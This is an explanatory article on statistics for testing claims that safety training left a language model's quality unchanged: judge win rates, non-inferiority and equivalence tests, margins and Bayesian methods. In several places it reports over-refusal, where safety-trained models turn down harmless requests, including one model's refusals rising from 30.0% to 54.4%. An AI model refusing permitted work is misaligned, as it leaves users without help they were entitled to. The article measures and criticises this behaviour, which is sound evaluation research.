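# When an automated judge finds no difference: testing claims that safety training left a model's quality unchanged

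## Safety training, automated judges and the claim of no degradation

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, acquires most of its abilities by learning to predict text. Its developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Part of this later stage, called safety training, is meant to stop the model from producing harmful output. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) examines the downsides of such training for speakers of different languages. It covers two main techniques: fine-tuning on examples of safe answers, and preference optimisation, which shifts the model towards answers that people or other models ranked higher. It leaves out earlier measures, such as filtering harmful text from the training data.

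Developers who publish a safety-trained model usually want to say that it is as useful as it was before the training. Checking this with people is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model compare answers from before and after the training, and report no significant difference. Anyone choosing a model or a training method may rely on that claim. It is easy to get wrong, because a comparison can fail to find a difference for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers.

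### What safety training changes, and what it may cost

Older safety training teaches a model when to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this can be brittle. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral terms how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused outright when the same question was worded slightly more suspiciously. Yuan and colleagues instead propose rewarding the content of the answer, a method OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is h × s, so an unsafe answer gets nothing, however helpful it is. When a full answer would break the rules, a safe answer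 can still get a substantial reward by offering general guidance. Given the neutral firework question, GPT-5 withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

Both kinds of training adjust parameters that the model also uses for everything else, so answers to harmless questions can change too. The obvious problem is over-refusal, where the model turns down a request that only sounds dangerous. Training can also make the answers the model does give less useful, which a count of refusals would miss. Yoon and colleagues compared four large models with versions stripped of their refusal behaviour, using harmless prompts that touch on sensitive subjects. Refusals explained most of the judge's preference for the stripped version on the prompts closest to the safety boundary, but little of it on two milder sets. Where both versions had complied, a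 second model labelled the reasons for each preference, and the most common was how usable and complete the information was.

Researchers call the loss the alignment tax or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

tax = Φ(original model) − Φ(safety-trained model)

Here Φ is a model's score on some chosen set of general tasks, and a positive result is a loss. The tax therefore depends on the tasks and how they are scored, and a model that loses nothing on one set may lose a lot on another. Terms also vary between papers. *SAVeR²* (2026) reserves "safety tax" for lost reasoning ability, while Yoon and colleagues measure a "safety cost", which is the rate at which a judge rates the answer of the model without safety alignment as more helpful.

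A developer has a reason to do less safety training if it visibly worsens the product, so a small loss of quality is a selling point for a training method. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) proposed adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's early training data. They reported a drop of at most 4 percentage points in average performance across seven benchmarks, and took this as a sign that the method could fit into existing training pipelines.

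### From two sets of answers to one number

In a model-graded comparison, the same model answers a fixed list of prompts before and after safety training. A script then pastes each prompt and its answers into instructions for the judge, a language model that grades the answers.

In a pairwise comparison the judge sees the two answers side by side, without the models' names, and returns a verdict. The instructions in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a paper on steering models away from several kinds of harm at once, are a good specimen. They tell the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to consider correctness, relevance, helpfulness, clarity, coherence and style, and to name a winner or a tie with a brief reason. The answers swap places from one prompt to the next, because a judge may favour an answer for its position. The verdicts then become a win rate:

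win rate = 100 × (W + T/2) / N

W is the number of prompts on which the model wins, T the number of ties and N the total number of prompts. A win rate of 50% means the judge has no overall preference. That paper compares each model with a fixed set of reference answers. For a before-and-after claim, comparing the two versions directly is more relevant.

Alternatively, the judge can mark each answer separately, and the developer compares the two averages. *DEFT* (2026), a paper on a cheaper way of aligning models, uses GPT-4 to mark answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and averages three rounds because GPT-4's marks vary. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade helpfulness from 1 to 4 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and averaged only the grades of answers that also passed as safe. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer the same as a useless one, as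 a single loss. Separate marks show how large the gap is, but a judge may give two answers an 8 even if it would prefer one when shown both.

People used to do this work, and their ratings are still the usual standard. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examined how commonly cited papers justify replacing human raters with language models. They question four assumptions that recur in these papers: that language models can stand in for human judgement, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they cost less. Early support for the first assumption came mostly from correlations with human labels, but the researchers who collected those labels often gave their raters vague instructions.

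### How much of a difference is chance

In a hypothetical comparison, representative of many real ones, a developer gives 805 prompts, the size of the widely used AlpacaEval set, to its original and safety-trained models. The automated judge prefers the safety-trained model's answer on 48.5% of the prompts, with each tie counted as half a win. The developer calculates a two-sided p-value of about 0.39 and writes that "safety training did not degrade quality".

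The p-value of 0.39 means that if the judge had no overall preference, so that each verdict was a coin toss, about 39 in 100 such comparisons would give a win rate at least 1.5 points away from 50%, in either direction. With few ties, chance typically moves a win rate over 805 prompts by about 1.8 points (50 divided by the square root of 805), so a gap of 1.5 points is unremarkable. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when p falls below 0.05, and a comparison that misses this threshold is a null result. The 0.39 is not the probability that the two models are equally good, because the calculation assumes from the start that the judge has no preference.

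A confidence interval is more useful here because it gives a range of long-run win rates for the safety-trained model that fit the judge's verdicts reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the long-run value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the invented comparison, the interval runs from about 45% to 52%. The results are therefore compatible with the judge slightly favouring the safety-trained model, but also with it preferring the original on 55 prompts in every 100, which many developers would call a loss.

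Before seeing the data, the developer has to decide how large a loss in quality would matter for the product. This means setting a margin, the largest loss that would still count as no meaningful degradation. Tests other than the one above can then support the claim that any loss is smaller than the margin.

### What published papers report

In a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

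Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, trained three small models to reason about safety before answering, and concluded that the method maintains or even improves general usefulness. They report AlpacaEval gains of 6.7, 7.9 and 10.0 points over the original models, but give no interval or margin. The AlpacaEval scores don't show that the model with the largest gain, Llama-3.2-3B, also lost 8.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers.

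A much better report comes from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*. They trained two models to assess the user's intent and commit to complying or refusing before they reply. GPT-5-mini marked the replies to MT-Bench from 1 to 10, which gave 160 marks per model, and the paper prints a 95% interval for every average. These are the results for the variant that Ma and colleagues trained without a judge:

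| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.20 ± 0.41 | 6.08 ± 0.52 |
| New system prompt, no safety training | 5.61 ± 0.40 | 7.33 ± 0.36 |
| New system prompt and safety training | 5.86 ± 0.39 | 7.36 ± 0.34 |

The Llama model's MT-Bench average ends 0.34 points lower than it began. The paper gives no interval for that difference, but treating the two sets of marks as independent gives roughly −0.9 to +0.2. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of almost a point on a ten-point scale to a small gain. (Both models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would probably give a narrower interval.) The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as modest, warns against over-interpreting small MT-Bench differences when the intervals are so wide, and singles out the rise in over-refusal as a real drawback. On one set of harmless prompts, the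 Llama model's refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4%. But the paper sets no margin, so a reader cannot tell how large a drop in the MT-Bench average the authors would have accepted.

In the Qwen column, nearly all of the 1.28-point gain between the top and bottom rows appeared with the new system prompt, before any training. Comparing only those two rows would wrongly credit the whole gain to safety training. To measure the effect of training, the two conditions compared must differ only in training.

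Developers also make the reverse claim, that training for helpfulness left safety intact, and support it in the same way. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, had models rewrite their own answers to sensitive prompts to be more helpful, and later trained the models on the results. As a first check, Gemma-4-31B compared the harmfulness of the old and rewritten answers. Depending on the model, it called 96.9% to 100% of pairs ties on one benchmark of 939 prompts, and 90.6% to 99.8% on another of 3,267. The researchers took this to mean that safety was preserved, again without setting a margin. They backed this up more than many do, with two further judges, separate safety tests and a comparison with human raters on a random sample of 50 pairs, where Gemma matched the majority on harmfulness 81.6% of the time. But if Gemma called nearly everything in that sample a tie, as it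 did elsewhere, then most of the disagreements were pairs in which people saw a difference and Gemma did not.

Work in neighbouring areas shows that stating a margin is practical. *SafeStart* (2026), which tests whether a cheaper way of running a model makes it less safe, sets a margin of 3 percentage points. *TextSeal* (2026) uses 5% when human raters compare watermarked text with ordinary text.

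### What could produce a win rate of 48.5%

The hypothetical developer's result has at least four possible explanations, and the p-value of 0.39 can't be used to tell which is correct. One is that the training did no harm, in which case the 1.5-point drop is noise and the published claim happens to be true.

Alternatively, safety training may have done some harm that 805 prompts were too few to show. The interval reaches down to 45%, so it is consistent with a loss of several points. This is the most familiar of the problems and in principle the simplest to fix, since more prompts make the interval narrower.

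Adding more test prompts does not help if the automated judge cannot detect the loss in quality. Suppose the safety-trained model now makes more errors in long calculations, or leaves a drug interaction out of a medical answer. A judge that cannot identify the right answer will choose by fluency or in effect at random, and random choices pull the win rate towards 50% whatever the training did. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of a safety prompt for medical models, acknowledges this limitation, describing its main result as "conditional on that judge, not a direct measure of clinical safety".

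The last possibility is that a bias in the judge happens to offset the loss in quality. Safety-trained models may lengthen their answers with warnings and caveats, and judges often favour longer answers whatever their quality. If poorer content lowers the safety-trained model's win rate from 50% by 5 percentage points and extra length raises it by 3.5, the judge will report 48.5%. Using more prompts would make the developer more confident in that figure without correcting the bias.

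## Testing for a loss smaller than a stated margin

A standard test starts from the assumption that two versions of a model are equally good, and a null result does little to support that assumption. To show that safety training did no meaningful harm, a developer has to assume that it did and collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. Statisticians developed tests of this kind to compare medicines, and the same reasoning applies to win rates. The tests need a margin because no amount of data can show that a loss is exactly zero, though data can rule out a loss of, for example, 3 points or more.

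### Why a null result is not enough

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a small or noisy sample can hide a real loss, so relying on null results rewards weak comparisons. If a safety-trained model would win only 45% of the time in the long run, a developer who tested it on 100 prompts would still get a null result more than four times in five.

Researchers in many fields make this mistake. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal concluded there was no effect. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* reports that in top economics journals, over 72% of the abstracts with a non-significant result present it as the absence of a meaningful relationship.

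Compression is a close parallel to safety training. A developer stores a model's parameters less precisely to make it cheaper to run, then reports that quality barely changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, model documentation and vendors' pages. None came with a margin stated in advance, and five came with too little information to assess numerically. Singh calls the claims unsupported by the evidence offered, but not false.

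The reading of a null result can change later, as it did for a filter that Anthropic announced in February 2025. The filter screens both what users send to Anthropic's Claude models and what the models reply, to stop people from tricking them into giving dangerous information. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, that this increase was "not statistically significant", and that the filter did not substantially increase over-refusal. Anthropic's announcement of the next version, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, lists the same figure among the old filter's drawbacks, as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, and doesn't mention significance. In the technical paper on the new version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) give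 0.38% as the old system's refusal rate rather than the increase in it, and write that this rate and the amount of computing required "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They reduced the rate to 0.05%.

Anthropic added a filter to a finished model and counted refusals, so this was not a before-and-after comparison of safety training, and no judge compared the quality of the answers. But the inference from "not significant" to "not substantial" is the same one developers make about win rates. A rise of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and whether that is tolerable depends on the product. If Anthropic had named the largest acceptable rise beforehand, say half a percentage point, readers could have checked whether the confidence interval stayed below it.

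### Non-inferiority tests

The claim that safety training "did not degrade quality" is about losses only, so the test that fits it is a non-inferiority test. Call the judge's long-run win rate for the safety-trained model θ and the margin m, both in percentage points. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: θ ≤ 50 − m (the loss is at least as large as the margin)
- Alternative: θ > 50 − m (the loss, if there is one, is smaller than the margin)

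The developer then calculates how far the observed win rate w lies above the lowest acceptable one, in units of its standard error SE, which is the typical size of the chance error in w:

z = (w − (50 − m)) / SE

If z is above 1.645, the developer can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. A model whose true loss equals the margin will wrongly pass this test about 5% of the time, and a model with a larger loss will pass less often.

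In the invented comparison, the judge preferred the safety-trained model on 48.5% of 805 prompts, with a standard error of 1.76 points. With a margin of 3 points, the lowest acceptable win rate is 47%. This gives z = (48.5 − 47) / 1.76 = 0.85 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.20, so the developer can't claim that the loss is smaller than 3 points, but the data don't show that it is larger either.

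A confidence bound gives the same result and more information. The one-sided 95% lower bound is w − 1.645 × SE, which here is 45.6%, below the 47% the model must exceed to pass. The data rule out a loss of more than 4.4 points but not a loss of 4 points, so readers who disagree with the 3-point margin can apply their own. To pass with 805 prompts and a 3-point margin, the safety-trained model would have needed a win rate of about 49.9%.

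For separate marks, the calculation uses the change in mark on each prompt. If the average change is d, the standard deviation of the changes is s and there are N prompts, the statistic is:

t = (d + m) / (s / √N)

The margin is now in marks, and a large positive t again supports non-inferiority. If we again treat the two sets of marks as independent, the lower bound for the Llama model in *ShallowDefend* is a loss of about 0.8 points. A developer could have called the result non-inferior only if they were willing to accept a loss that large.

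### Equivalence tests

The claim that safety training "left quality unchanged" is stronger than non-inferiority because it rules out large gains as well as large losses. The usual way to test it is with two one-sided tests, or TOST, a procedure that Donald Schuirmann examined in a 1987 paper on whether two formulations of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. The first test is the non-inferiority test above. The second starts from the null hypothesis that θ ≥ 50 + m, meaning the gain is at least as large as the margin, and rejects it if (w − (50 + m)) / SE is below −1.645. The developer can claim equivalence only if both tests reject, so reporting the larger of the two p-values is enough. In the invented comparison, the second test gives −2.56 and a p-value of 0.005, which rejects a gain of 3 points or more. The first test does not reject, however, so the overall p-value is 0.20.

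Lakens gives an example in which both tests succeed. An earlier study had found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. In a larger replication, the two groups' average judgements were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The replication could therefore reject any effect larger than the margin, which is much more informative than failing to find a difference.

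The interval version of TOST uses a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side to match the two tests. The result counts as equivalent if the whole interval lies within the margin. In the invented comparison, the interval runs from 45.6% to 51.4%, so it extends below the margin of 47% to 53% and does not show equivalence. Some guides are stricter, such as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), which recommends a 95% interval, leaving 2.5% on each side.

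The choice between a 90% and a 95% interval can decide a close case. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares a small model for adjusting sound settings with GPT-4o mini, using listeners' ratings on a five-point scale and a margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference is +0.002 to +0.229, which is within the margin, so the two models count as equivalent. A 95% interval calculated from the same figures would end at about 0.25, at the margin.

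An equivalence test can fail because the new version is better, so it is not always the right test. Yuan An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, had two language models mark about 1,000 mathematics questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, alongside two similar sets written by language models. The overall averages were close, with one judge giving the SAT questions 4.64 out of 5 and the generated sets 4.68 and 4.66. But the three sets were equivalent on only 9 to 12 of the 24 marking criteria, depending on the judge and the analysis. The criteria on difficulty and engagement failed with both judges, and both gave the generated sets higher averages on them than the SAT questions. A non-inferiority test might well have passed these criteria.

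A developer who only needs to exclude a loss can use the one-sided test. An apparent gain is still worth checking, because there is rarely much reason to expect safety training to improve a model's answers to harmless prompts. A win rate of 58% would pass a non-inferiority test, but it might reflect a bias in the judge toward longer answers.

Reporting that a test had 80% power to detect a 5-point loss and found no significant difference does not show that the loss is smaller than 5 points. A test with 805 prompts would have that power. But if the win rate were 46.6%, the difference from 50% would just miss significance, with a p-value of about 0.053, and the one-sided lower bound would be 43.7%, so the data would be consistent with a 6-point loss.

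### The four possible outcomes

A developer can run an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test on the same data, and either test can give a significant result without the other. This table uses a 3-point margin and invented results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | 90% interval inside 47–53% | 90% interval reaches outside 47–53% |
|---|---|---|
| **95% interval includes 50%** | No significant difference, and equivalent: 49.5% on 3,200 prompts (48.0–51.0%) | Inconclusive: 48.5% on 805 prompts (45.6–51.4%) |
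| **95% interval excludes 50%** | Significantly different, but equivalent: 48.5% on 10,000 prompts (47.7–49.3%) | Significantly different, and not shown to be equivalent: 45.0% on 805 prompts (42.1–47.9%) |

A win rate of 48.5% is a null result that supports no claim with 805 prompts, but with 10,000 it is a statistically significant loss that is smaller than the margin. The second result is much better news for the developer, although a reader who looked only for the word "significant" would conclude the opposite.

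In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) inferred equivalence from a null result. They were studying how judges react to superficial features of an answer, so they had to show that their edits to length and tone had not changed its quality. For each kind of edit, human annotators compared 250 edited answers with the originals on four aspects of quality, using a five-point scale on which 3 meant equally good. The average ratings ranged from 2.94 to 3.02, and none differed significantly from 3 (the smallest p-value was 0.086).

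Xu and colleagues recognised that this was not enough and ran TOST with a margin of 0.30 points, fixed in advance. All eight averages passed easily. The lowest, 2.94 for the overall quality of answers edited for length, has a 90% interval of roughly 2.88 to 3.00, so it would have passed even with a margin of 0.12. The result is therefore convincing even if 0.30 seems too generous. However, it applies to the average, and raters judged the edited answer worse in 6.3% of the individual ratings for that aspect.

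A difference can be significant and still lie within the margin, as in *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean. A program checks the answers against known solutions, so there is no judge. Choi and colleagues tested whether models do equally well on the same kinds of puzzle in both languages, with a margin of 10 percentage points. On three kinds of puzzle, with 900 matched pairs per model, four of the twelve models had significantly different accuracy in the two languages. The largest gap was 4.8 points, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all twelve passed the equivalence test.

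That result depends heavily on the margin. Choi and colleagues had sorted the puzzles into difficulty levels with a tolerance of 10 points either way, so a smaller gap between languages is finer than the benchmark's difficulty scale. That is a sensible reason to use a 10-point margin for this benchmark, but it would not justify one for a claim about safety training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could not have passed with a 3-point margin, because the observed gap is larger than that.

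*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* contains both clear and inconclusive results. Researchers measure a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers, but many companies' interfaces return only the few highest. In the audit, leaving out the rest did not distort the measurement. It changed calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by at most 0.00006, against a margin of 0.02.

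Another test compared three pairs of measurement settings on 198 difficult science questions, with a margin of 0.015 on a different error score. All three comparisons were inconclusive. For the pair that varied the randomness of the model's output, the interval excluded zero, so there was a detectable difference, but it may or may not have been larger than the margin. A conventional analysis would have reported one significant effect and two cases of "no difference". Testing against the margin shows that 198 questions were too few to settle any of the three comparisons.

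The bottom-right cell of the table covers both a loss that may exceed the margin and one that definitely does. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) describe three-sided testing, which separates these cases by testing simultaneously whether an effect is below, within or above the margins. In the invented example with a win rate of 45.0%, the interval reaches 47.9%, so the loss might still be under 3 points. If the win rate had been 42%, the whole interval would lie below 47%, and the developer would have evidence of meaningful degradation.

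### Choosing and defending a margin

A 3-point margin on the win rate allows safety training to make a net 6 answers in every 100 clearly worse, if the judge detects every one of them. Suppose 6 answers in 100 become worse and the judge picks each model equally often on the other 94. The safety-trained model then wins about 47% of the comparisons, 3 points below an even split. A judge that misses some of the worse answers will report a smaller loss than the real one, so the same margin permits more damage. Six in 100 might be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests recipes but far too many for one that answers medical questions.

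The best margins come from what people notice or need. For back pain measured on a 100 mm scale, *Making 'null effects' informative* cites 9 mm as the smallest meaningful difference, because that is where patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same. A developer could similarly find out how far win rate must drop before users complain or switch models. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests tying the margin to an existing commitment, such as a service agreement with customers, rather than a round number. Safety training has no shared standard for the margin, but some fields do. Tomek and colleagues give the example of generic drugs, where the 90% interval for the ratio of the new drug's average measurement to the old one's must fall between 0.80 and 1.25.

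Other margins are based on the spread of the data. An used 0.2 standard deviations, by convention a small effect, and argued that 0.1 would need impractically large samples while 0.3 would be too lenient. The audio paper defended its 0.25-point margin by noting that a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have allowed 0.44. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) looks at whether a language model can replace one member of a group of human annotators, and sets the margin at a fraction of the variation among the humans. These rules are easy to apply, but noisier ratings widen the margin, so a developer with careless raters would be allowed a bigger loss.

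Lakens suggests that researchers with no practical or theoretical basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to test for. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is about 0.41 standard deviations. This may be reasonable for a psychologist exploring a new question, but it suits a developer's claim badly, because a company that spends less on testing can call a larger loss negligible.

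Whatever the reasoning behind the margin, the developer has to fix it before seeing the results. The invented comparison fails with a margin of 3 points and also with 4, where the p-value is 0.08, but passes with 5, where it is 0.02. A developer who saw the 48.5% first could choose 5 points, justify that choice and publish a successful non-inferiority test. Some margin will always be wide enough, so a developer who chooses it afterwards can always pass the test, and the 5% error rate no longer applies. Recording the margin in a dated public plan is a simple way to prove that it was chosen first.

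Reporting the smallest margin that a result would have passed is still useful, as long as it is labelled accurately. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the figures "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. For one replication with 33 items, the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, which is too large to be a defensible margin, so the paper classes the result as inconclusive. For the invented comparison, the bound is 4.4 points.

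*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports both kinds of margin. A judge gave each model a pass or fail on 635 rules, and the study fixed a margin of 5 points in advance. GPT-5.3-chat, with some supporting software, was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. Equivalence to Opus 4.6 would have needed a margin of 7 points, so the paper claims only "near-parity" there, and the best result for GPT-4.1 would have needed 12. Because the 5-point margin was set beforehand, these larger margins show how far each comparison fell short.

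A margin on an average does not limit changes in individual answers. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems and found accuracies of 74.28% and 73.70%. Between the first version and the second, 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right. Safety training could similarly leave a win rate almost unchanged while making casual conversation a little more pleasant and medical answers a little less complete. If some kinds of prompt matter more than others, the developer can set a separate margin for each kind and require the model to pass them all. Requiring a pass on every test needs no statistical correction for running several tests, because each extra requirement only makes the claim harder to support.

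### Small losses that add up

If developers compare each new version of a model only with the one before, every loss in quality can be smaller than the margin while the losses add up over rounds of training. Statisticians who work on drug trials call this biocreep. A slightly worse drug passes a non-inferiority test, becomes the standard treatment, and serves as the comparison for the next slightly worse drug.

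Win rates across several versions are easy to calculate if preferences are consistent enough for the odds to multiply from one version to the next, as chess ratings assume. A version that wins 47% of the time against its predecessor has odds of 47 to 53. After five such steps, the latest version would win about 35% of the time against the original, and after ten about 23%. A test with a 3-point margin would catch most losses of 3 points. But given enough prompts, it would usually pass a version that had lost 1 point, and ten such losses would lower the win rate against the original to about 40%.

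*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* acknowledges the same gap in its own equivalence results, which do not limit how effects below the bound might accumulate over repeated generations. The straightforward remedy is to keep the original model and compare every later version with both the original and its immediate predecessor. This works well for successive rounds of safety training on one model. If the developer also improves the model's abilities between rounds, those gains can hide losses from the safety training, so each round needs its own comparison of versions that differ only in that training.

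The developer could also divide one total margin among the rounds. If five rounds shared a 3-point margin equally, each would get 0.6 points. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the margin, so each comparison would need about 25 times as many prompts as it would with the full 3 points.

### Bayesian alternatives

Unlike these tests, Bayesian methods give the probability that the loss is smaller than the margin, which is what most readers want to know. The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which win rates seemed plausible before the comparison, and updates it with the judge's verdicts to get a posterior distribution.

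The Bayesian counterpart of an equivalence test measures how much of the posterior lies inside a region of practical equivalence, here win rates from 47% to 53%. (*The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* uses the same term for a non-Bayesian test.) If every win rate was equally plausible beforehand, the invented comparison gives about an 80% probability that the true win rate is within the region and about a 20% probability that it is below 47%. One common rule is to declare equivalence only if the central 95% of the posterior fits inside the region. Here that interval runs from 45.0% to 52.0%, so the result is again inconclusive.

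With such a neutral prior, the Bayesian calculation gives almost the same information as the non-inferiority test. The 20% probability of an unacceptable loss equals the p-value of 0.20, although the two mean different things. The developer can use this probability directly in a decision. A one-in-five chance of losing more than 3 points might be worth taking for a large improvement in safety, but not for a trivial one. A prior can also include earlier evidence. If each of the last ten rounds of similar training led to a loss of less than a point, it is reasonable to expect a small loss again, though a sceptical reader should be able to see how much of the conclusion comes from that expectation.

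A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each predicted the data. Usually, one hypothesis is that the true win rate is exactly 50% and the other is that it differs from 50% by some unknown amount. Unlike an ordinary p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore favour "no difference". But the result depends on which differences the analyst treats as plausible under the second hypothesis. Suppose the analyst describes the plausible win rates with a bell curve centred on 50%. If the curve's standard deviation is 5 points, the data in the invented comparison favour "no difference" by a factor of about 2.2. For the same verdicts, the factor rises to about 4.1 with a standard deviation of 10 points and falls to about 1.2 with 2 points. A developer could therefore make the evidence for "no difference" look stronger just by assuming that any effect of safety training would be large.

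The usual Bayes factor also does not depend on the margin. It can favour a win rate of exactly 50% over a vague alternative even when a loss of more than 3 points remains quite possible. A better version compares win rates above 47% with those below. With the 5-point bell curve as the prior, the odds that the loss is acceptable rise from about 2.6 to 1 before the 805 verdicts to 5.3 to 1 afterwards, a Bayes factor of 2. Much of the final confidence therefore comes from the prior.

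## Choosing the prompts and the measure of quality

A non-inferiority test supports a claim only about the measure and prompts it used, and a model's quality can be unchanged on one measure but not on another. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of safe and harmful answers to favour the safe ones. The average score GPT-4o gave the model's conversations rose slightly, from 8.17 to 8.26 out of 10, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 81.2% to 70.2%.

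### A win rate ignores the size of a loss

Because a win rate counts every loss the same, it can rise while the answers get much worse. Take an invented model that earns 7 out of 10 on every prompt. After safety training, 55% of its answers are slightly better, at 7.5, and the other 45% are useless, at 1. A judge that ranks every pair correctly gives the safety-trained model a win rate of 55%, but the average mark falls from 7 to about 4.6:

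average change = 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × (−6) ≈ −2.4

With 805 prompts, that win rate would easily pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin. It would even count as an improvement under an ordinary significance test, and more prompts would only strengthen that conclusion.

Safety training can produce a milder version of this, because a refusal is nearly useless as an answer and refusals usually affect a small share of prompts. If a model newly refuses 3% of harmless requests, it loses all of those comparisons. If the judge prefers its answers on 52% of the remaining prompts, perhaps because the tone is friendlier, its overall win rate is still 50.4%.

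Graded marks would reveal the loss in the first example, because a non-inferiority test on the average change in mark would fail badly. But an average can hide rare, severe losses. It drops by 0.1 if one answer in ten loses a point, and also if one answer in 60 loses six points and goes from good to useless. The developer should therefore publish the distribution of the changes, or at least the share of prompts on which the mark fell by three points or more. Some large drops will happen by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and judges' marks vary too. Running the original model twice and comparing the marks for its two sets of answers shows how many large drops to expect by chance alone.

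Some failures are bad enough to count separately, such as refusing a harmless request or leaving a dangerous drug interaction out of medical advice. The developer should define these in advance, count them for both versions, and allow a much smaller increase in them than in ordinary losses. Measuring rare failures takes many prompts. If none of 805 answers fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 0.37%. At that rate, a product that answers a million questions a day would fail 3,700 times a day.

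### Averages that hide opposite changes

Suppose that 605 of the 805 prompts in the invented comparison are everyday requests and that the other 200 need calculation or specialist knowledge. The overall win rate of 48.5% could then come from these results:

| Prompts | Number | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 605 | 52% | 48–56% |
| Calculation or specialist knowledge | 200 | 38% | 31–45% |
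| All prompts | 805 | 48.5% | 45–52% |

The everyday requests pass a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, while the harder prompts show a large and statistically significant loss. The same two win rates would average 50.6% if hard prompts made up 10% of the set, and 45% if they made up half. A developer can therefore shift the overall win rate by several points by changing the mix of prompts, without changing the model.

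An average over several benchmarks can hide losses on some of them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) tests a safety-tuning method called ABS-Align on four small models. Averaged over the paper's five benchmarks, every model improved, by 0.7 to 3.1 points. The models gained between 9 and 14 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and without that benchmark the average fell slightly for three of the four. Llama-3.2-3B gained 2.0 points on the five-benchmark average but lost 3.15 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The paper reports each change separately, so readers can see these losses.

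An average is even harder to interpret when it combines different kinds of score. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add safety examples and general tasks to a model's training before it learns to follow instructions. Their "utility" score averages a win rate on AlpacaEval with accuracy on six other benchmarks, and it rose from 70.3 to 77.1 for Qwen3-8B. A fall of 14 points in one of the seven scores would lower the average by only 2 points. The general tasks probably account for much of the gain, so we can't tell from the figure how much the safety examples alone reduced quality. Zhao and colleagues left two mathematics benchmarks out of the main average because the training data drew on the same sources as those benchmarks, and any developer should take the same precaution.

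Developers have to choose the groups of prompts before they see the results. Someone who splits the prompts into 20 groups afterwards and tests each one has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference, even if the training changed nothing.

### Requiring every domain to pass

"No loss in any domain" is a different claim from "no loss on average". It requires the model to pass a separate non-inferiority test in each domain, which greatly reduces the power, meaning the chance that an unharmed model passes every test.

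Suppose there are eight domains and each test has 80% power. If the tests are independent, a model that lost no quality in any domain passes all eight with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. To raise that to 80%, each test needs about 97% power, which requires roughly twice as many prompts per domain. With a 3-point margin on the win rate, each domain needs about 3,500 prompts, or 28,000 in all.

Dividing an existing prompt set into domains leaves far too few prompts in each. If the 805 prompts covered eight domains equally, each would have about 100, and the safety-trained model would need a win rate above 55% in every domain to pass. MT-Bench has 80 conversations in eight categories, so a claim about coding or reasoning alone would rest on ten conversations.

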